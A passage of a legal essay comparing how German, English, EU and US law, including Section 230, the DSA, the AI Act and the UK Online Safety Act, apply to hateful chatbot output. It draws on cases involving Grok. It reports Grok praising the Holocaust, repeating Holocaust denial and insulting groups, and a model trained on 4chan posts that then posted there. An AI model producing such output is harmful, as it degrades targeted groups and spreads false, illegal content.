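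Germany punishes much more speech. Section 130 of its criminal code covers anyone who incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or attacks its members' human dignity by maligning them, in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace, even if no disturbance follows. The section also covers distributing such material to the public, with exceptions for purposes such as art, research and teaching. Publicly approving of or denying the Holocaust is an offence under the same section. These offences all require intent, but German courts treat people as acting intentionally if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it. Since 2021, section 192a has also made it a crime to send unsolicited degrading material about a protected group to a member of such a group. Legislators wrote it to cover hate mail, so the material doesn't have to reach a wider audience.

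In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 treats racial hatred more strictly than other kinds. Publishing threatening, abusive or insulting written material is an offence if the publisher intends to stir up racial hatred, or if the material is likely to stir it up in the circumstances. A publisher who didn't intend this has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what the material contained and had no reason to suspect that it was threatening, abusive or insulting. For hatred based on religion or sexual orientation, the material must be threatening and the publisher must intend to stir up hatred.

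A 2008 EU decision requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. States must also punish people who publicly condone or deny genocide in a way that is likely to incite violence or hatred. The decision does not cover hatred based on sex, sexuality or disability, but it is only a minimum, and many states cover these in their own laws.

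| Offence | State of mind | Audience | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: incitement | Aim of producing imminent lawless action | No fixed requirement | Lawless action must be imminent and likely |
| Germany: section 130 | Intent, including knowing acceptance | Public, for distribution and Holocaust denial | Usually, words suited to disturbing the peace |
| England and Wales: publishing racially inflammatory material | Intent, or a likely effect without an innocent excuse | The public or a section of it | Needed only if there was no intent |
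| EU minimum | Intent | Public | Needed for genocide denial; states may add a similar test for incitement |

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok publicly praised the Holocaust on a social network. Such a reply would probably be lawful in the United States even if a person had written it, because it doesn't threaten anyone in particular or call for an immediate attack.

In Germany, the words and the public setting both fit section 130, but the offence also requires a person who acted with intent. An engineer who wrote a careless instruction didn't knowingly accept that the model would praise genocide. An executive who learned what the chatbot was posting and chose to leave it running would be much easier to prosecute, and so would a user who prompted the reply because he wanted the words published. The company can't be convicted, because German criminal law applies only to individuals. The EU minimum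 requires states to hold companies liable for poor supervision, but only when it allowed an employee to commit the offence for the company's benefit.

English law applies more easily to this case because the offence can depend on the likely effect of the words. If the company counts as the publisher of its chatbot's replies, it would have to prove that it had no reason to suspect they might be abusive. That would be hard if the chatbot had produced such replies before. The same post about Muslims would probably not be an offence, because English law treats Muslims as a religious group and prosecutors would have to prove intent.

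A man who asks a chatbot for a demeaning joke at home and shows it to nobody has not incited anyone or published anything, so none of the offences in the table applies. Section 192a doesn't apply either, because he asked for the joke. The UK's Communications Act 2003 poses a slightly greater risk, since it covers sending a grossly offensive message over a public network, and English courts have applied it to police officers' messages in a private WhatsApp group. But those officers were writing to one another, and prosecuting someone for what he typed to a machine would be hard to justify.

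An unprompted insult to a Jewish user in a private chat comes closer to a crime. It is degrading, unrequested and addressed to a member of the group, as section 192a requires. The only missing element is intent, because no one meant to send it.

### The American constitutional debate

An American legislature could pass a new law regulating model outputs, but courts might strike it down under the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. The outcome would depend partly on whose freedom is at stake when a model produces the words.

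Salib argues that outputs are nobody's protected speech. Developers build language models to express almost any opinion, including many the developers have never considered or would reject. A model asked for its favourite number, for example, will rarely give its programmers' favourite. Salib compares developers to parents, who don't speak through their children, and users to people in a conversation, who don't speak each other's words. The model has no speech rights of its own because the First Amendment protects only human speakers within American jurisdiction. Corporations have speech rights only so that people don't lose theirs by acting through a company, so a company has no such right in outputs that aren't any person's speech.

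This argument is more convincing for some outputs than for others. Someone who tells a model exactly what a letter should say, and has it fix the grammar, is plainly expressing himself. Salib allows for narrow exceptions. A developer that instructs its model to be blunt about political correctness has also made a choice about its message, though not about each sentence.

Other scholars do find a speaker. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute bots' outputs to their programmers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think outputs will often be their creators' speech, while Cass Sunstein emphasises the user's speech. The Supreme Court's view that social media companies make expressive choices when they select posts gives developers some support. It supports their right to decide what a model should refuse more clearly than a right to every sentence the model produces.

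An argument based on a reader's right to receive information doesn't require identifying a speaker. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. He had no First Amendment right to enter the country, but the Court accepted that his audience had an interest in hearing him. It still ruled for the government, which needed only a legitimate and genuine reason for its decision. Salib thinks courts could similarly treat outputs as unprotected speech that people have some right to hear. Alternatively, they could treat models as tools for producing speech, like theatres. The Court has let a city restrict where adult cinemas operate because the city's aim was to prevent crime, not to suppress films.

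Either approach would let the government regulate model outputs more freely than human speech, but even Salib is unsure whether a ban on bigoted outputs would be constitutional. The law in *Kleindienst* disfavoured one ideology, communism, but the case concerned immigration and national security, and judges may not extend it to chatbots. A ban would have a better chance if courts saw models as tools. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed heavier sentences for crimes motivated by bias, partly because such crimes do more harm. A legislature would likewise have to point to concrete harm from bigoted outputs, such as people losing work, and not just their offensiveness.

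Salib suggests that cautious legislators write broader rules, such as rules against all threats and fighting words from AI systems, which would also cover the racist ones. This is sensible advice for passing a law that lasts, but such rules would not cover most hateful outputs, because a stereotype isn't a threat and a contemptuous paragraph on a screen is unlikely to start a fight.

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the constitutional question in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old boy had sued over his suicide, which followed long conversations with a companion chatbot. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's outputs were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The ruling is consistent with both Salib's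 view and the reader's right, and it doesn't bind other courts.

### The reader's right in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly includes the reader's right to receive information. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, argues that this right is enough to bring model outputs within freedom of expression. He quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that censoring a political novel is as bad for readers when an algorithm wrote it as when Tolstoy did. He also thinks that looking for a speaker may be hopeless, because models can depart from what their programmers put in.

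In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), law professors who used YouTube complained that Turkey had blocked the whole site over ten pages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted them as victims even though the order wasn't aimed at them, and found a violation of Article 10. By the same reasoning, people who use a chatbot could challenge a law that restricts what it can output, even if the chatbot has no rights and its developer doesn't complain.

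Bassini distinguishes coverage from protection. If Article 10 covers an output, a state can still restrict it, but only with a good justification. He accepts that states could prohibit outputs whose content is illegal. The Strasbourg court has often let states punish human hate speech and gives Holocaust denial no protection, and a reader's interest in getting such material from a machine is unlikely to weigh more than a human speaker's interest in expressing it. Coverage matters more for text that is offensive but lawful. For example, a state that made chatbots refuse every slur would have to justify the law in light of its effect on novelists and their readers.

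Bassini sets aside the role of users who write prompts because he thinks they have less power to shape public debate. His account is therefore less complete for the private joke, where the man who asks for it has an interest in expressing himself as well as in receiving the text.

### When someone can sue

A person can sue a company that hasn't committed a crime, but in the United States an insult to a whole group rarely gives anyone grounds to do so. Grok's remarks about Jews in general, for example, gave no individual reader an obvious basis for a lawsuit. But a false accusation against an identifiable woman, such as a claim that she celebrated children's deaths, could be defamatory.

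In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a racist lie about his neighbour on X, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not X. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) conclude in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that this immunity probably doesn't cover a company whose own model composes new text. The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230 have said the same.

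Whether a company is immune from liability depends largely on how its system works. A tool that only quotes existing web pages resembles a search engine, and courts have generally given search engines immunity for the extracts they display. A tool that retrieves pages and paraphrases them is harder to classify, because it can add claims that appear in none of the pages. A company that only hosts another developer's model is probably immune, though the developer may not be.

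Henderson and colleagues also identify a perverse incentive for companies to supervise their models less. A company that hires people to write examples and correct a model's behaviour looks more like the author of the model's outputs. If it relied on ratings from ordinary users instead, it would have a better claim to immunity, but malicious users could then teach the model to be hateful, as they did with Microsoft's Tay.

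Companies will also find it hard to claim both constitutional protection and immunity for the same text. If an output is the company's own expression, it isn't information from somebody else. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. A lower court had dismissed the case under section 230, but the appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, so immunity didn't cover them. Other courts may disagree. Bassini thinks the Supreme Court has implied that a platform can have speech rights and still be an intermediary.

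Losing immunity doesn't by itself make a company liable. Defamation requires that the false statement reach a third person, so a woman who asks a chatbot about herself can't sue for defamation over an answer only she reads. A plaintiff usually also has to show that the company was at fault. Some offences require knowledge or intent, which Henderson and colleagues think would be nearly impossible to prove against a developer whose system produces so much text. It would be easier to prove against someone who trains a model specifically to be hateful. One researcher trained a model on hateful posts from the forum 4chan and then let it post there automatically.

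*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A warning about mistakes is much less relevant to a racial insult, which can hurt people whether or not anyone takes it as fact. Neither OpenAI nor Character Technologies relied on section 230 in these cases, so the courts didn't decide whether it covers a company's own model.

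A German court has been more willing to hold a developer responsible. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court provisionally ordered xAI to stop spreading Grok's false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the post on Grok's account as xAI's own statement, and that reasoning could also apply to an insult.

In June 2026 the British Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the High Court over sexualised images of her that users had made with Grok. She argues that xAI misused her private information and broke data protection law, even though users wrote the prompts (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). If she wins, developers will find it harder to blame users for what a model produces. But a victory might not help the targets of hateful text, because an insult to Muslims in general needn't use anyone's personal information.

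xAI, meanwhile, has gone after a user. Masnick and Bode, who write for the site Techdirt, report that in July 2026 the company, itself facing lawsuits over sexual images made with Grok, sued a user over such images. For an unprompted insult, there would be no comparable user to sue.

### The EU's rules for platforms and AI

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, doesn't define hate speech. It relies on other EU laws and national laws to determine what is illegal, so the same post can be illegal in one member state and lawful in another. Companies that host users' posts aren't liable for illegal ones unless they know about them and fail to act. Bassini doubts that AI providers fit this exemption, since their systems help create content instead of just storing what users supply. Even without the exemption, a provider is liable only if another law makes it liable.

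The DSA gives the largest platforms and search engines an additional duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. This duty suits model outputs better than criminal law does because it applies whether or not anyone intended a particular sentence. Its effectiveness depends on companies assessing the right things. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. Otherwise, a platform could avoid scrutiny of its riskiest feature by leaving it out of the report.

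On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that search is only part of how people use ChatGPT, and that ordinary chat doesn't necessarily involve searching the web. The chat function might count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, OpenAI could have to consider a hateful answer that draws on web pages but not the same answer written without them.

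The AI Act also barely addresses hateful text. The practices it bans include some harmful forms of manipulation and, since December 2026, "nudification" tools, but not producing racist text. Its transparency rules require chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with a machine, which may help a reader interpret an insult but doesn't prevent it. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. This might cover a model that regularly produced racist abuse across many products, but almost certainly not one that tended to write helpless heroines.

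### Britain's Online Safety Act

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 mainly with social networks and search engines in mind. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share its outputs with one another on the service, or if it searches several websites. As passed, the Act did not apply its duties on illegal content to most private conversations with other chatbots. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

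A service within the Act must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, including material that stirs up racial hatred. If children are likely to use the service, it must also protect them from some lawful material, including abuse that targets people for their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. So a company may have to keep children from seeing a reply that is legal for adults to read.

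Under the Act, a platform judging whether a bot's post is illegal must consider the conduct and state of mind of the person who can be assumed to control the bot. The platform can therefore remove a racist post without deciding whether software can feel hatred, but it may attribute an intention to the operator that they never had.

It is harder to tell how the Act applies to Grok. The relevant duties concern content from users, and a bot can count as a user only if the platform doesn't control it. X and xAI belong to the same group, so Grok may not count as a user. But the Act also treats content as a user's own if the user produced it with an automated tool, and someone who asks Grok to write racist abuse has arguably done so. That argument is weaker when a user asked an innocent question and got an insult about Jews.

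### Official action over Grok's hateful text

Grok's posts of July 2025 were probably lawful in the United States, where legislators sent a letter of complaint. Turkey went further that month, when a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's replies. Prosecutors said these had insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. Abuse of believers can be hateful, but presidents and national founders are not a protected group, so much of this case was about criticism of the powerful. Grok's replies also abused Polish politicians, and Poland's digital affairs minister promised to report Grok to the European Commission.

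The Commission has fined X 120 million euros under the DSA for matters such as misleading blue checkmarks, not for hateful text, and the US government is supporting X's attempt to have a court annul the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle's account of that investigation concerns sexual images, where illegality is least in doubt. She worries that if regulators can't enforce the law against such images, they will do worse with more contested content.

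France has gone furthest on hateful text. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation of X in January 2025 over its algorithm. In November they added French-language posts in which Grok repeated Holocaust deniers' claims about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. French law makes it a crime to contest the reality of Nazi crimes, and ministers who reported the posts called them "manifestly illicit", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). The investigation later expanded to sexual deepfakes, and authorities searched X's French offices in February 2026.

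Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk to an interview in April, but he didn't attend. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that by 7 May investigating judges had taken charge of the case. The prosecutor was asking them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation, which can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. Musk has called the case politically motivated.

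Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* describes one of the suspected offences as complicity in Grok's denial of crimes against humanity. An accomplice normally helps someone else commit an offence, but Grok can't be convicted of anything. If the case reaches trial, prosecutors will have to identify a person or company that made the denial, or persuade the court that someone can be an accomplice to a chatbot.
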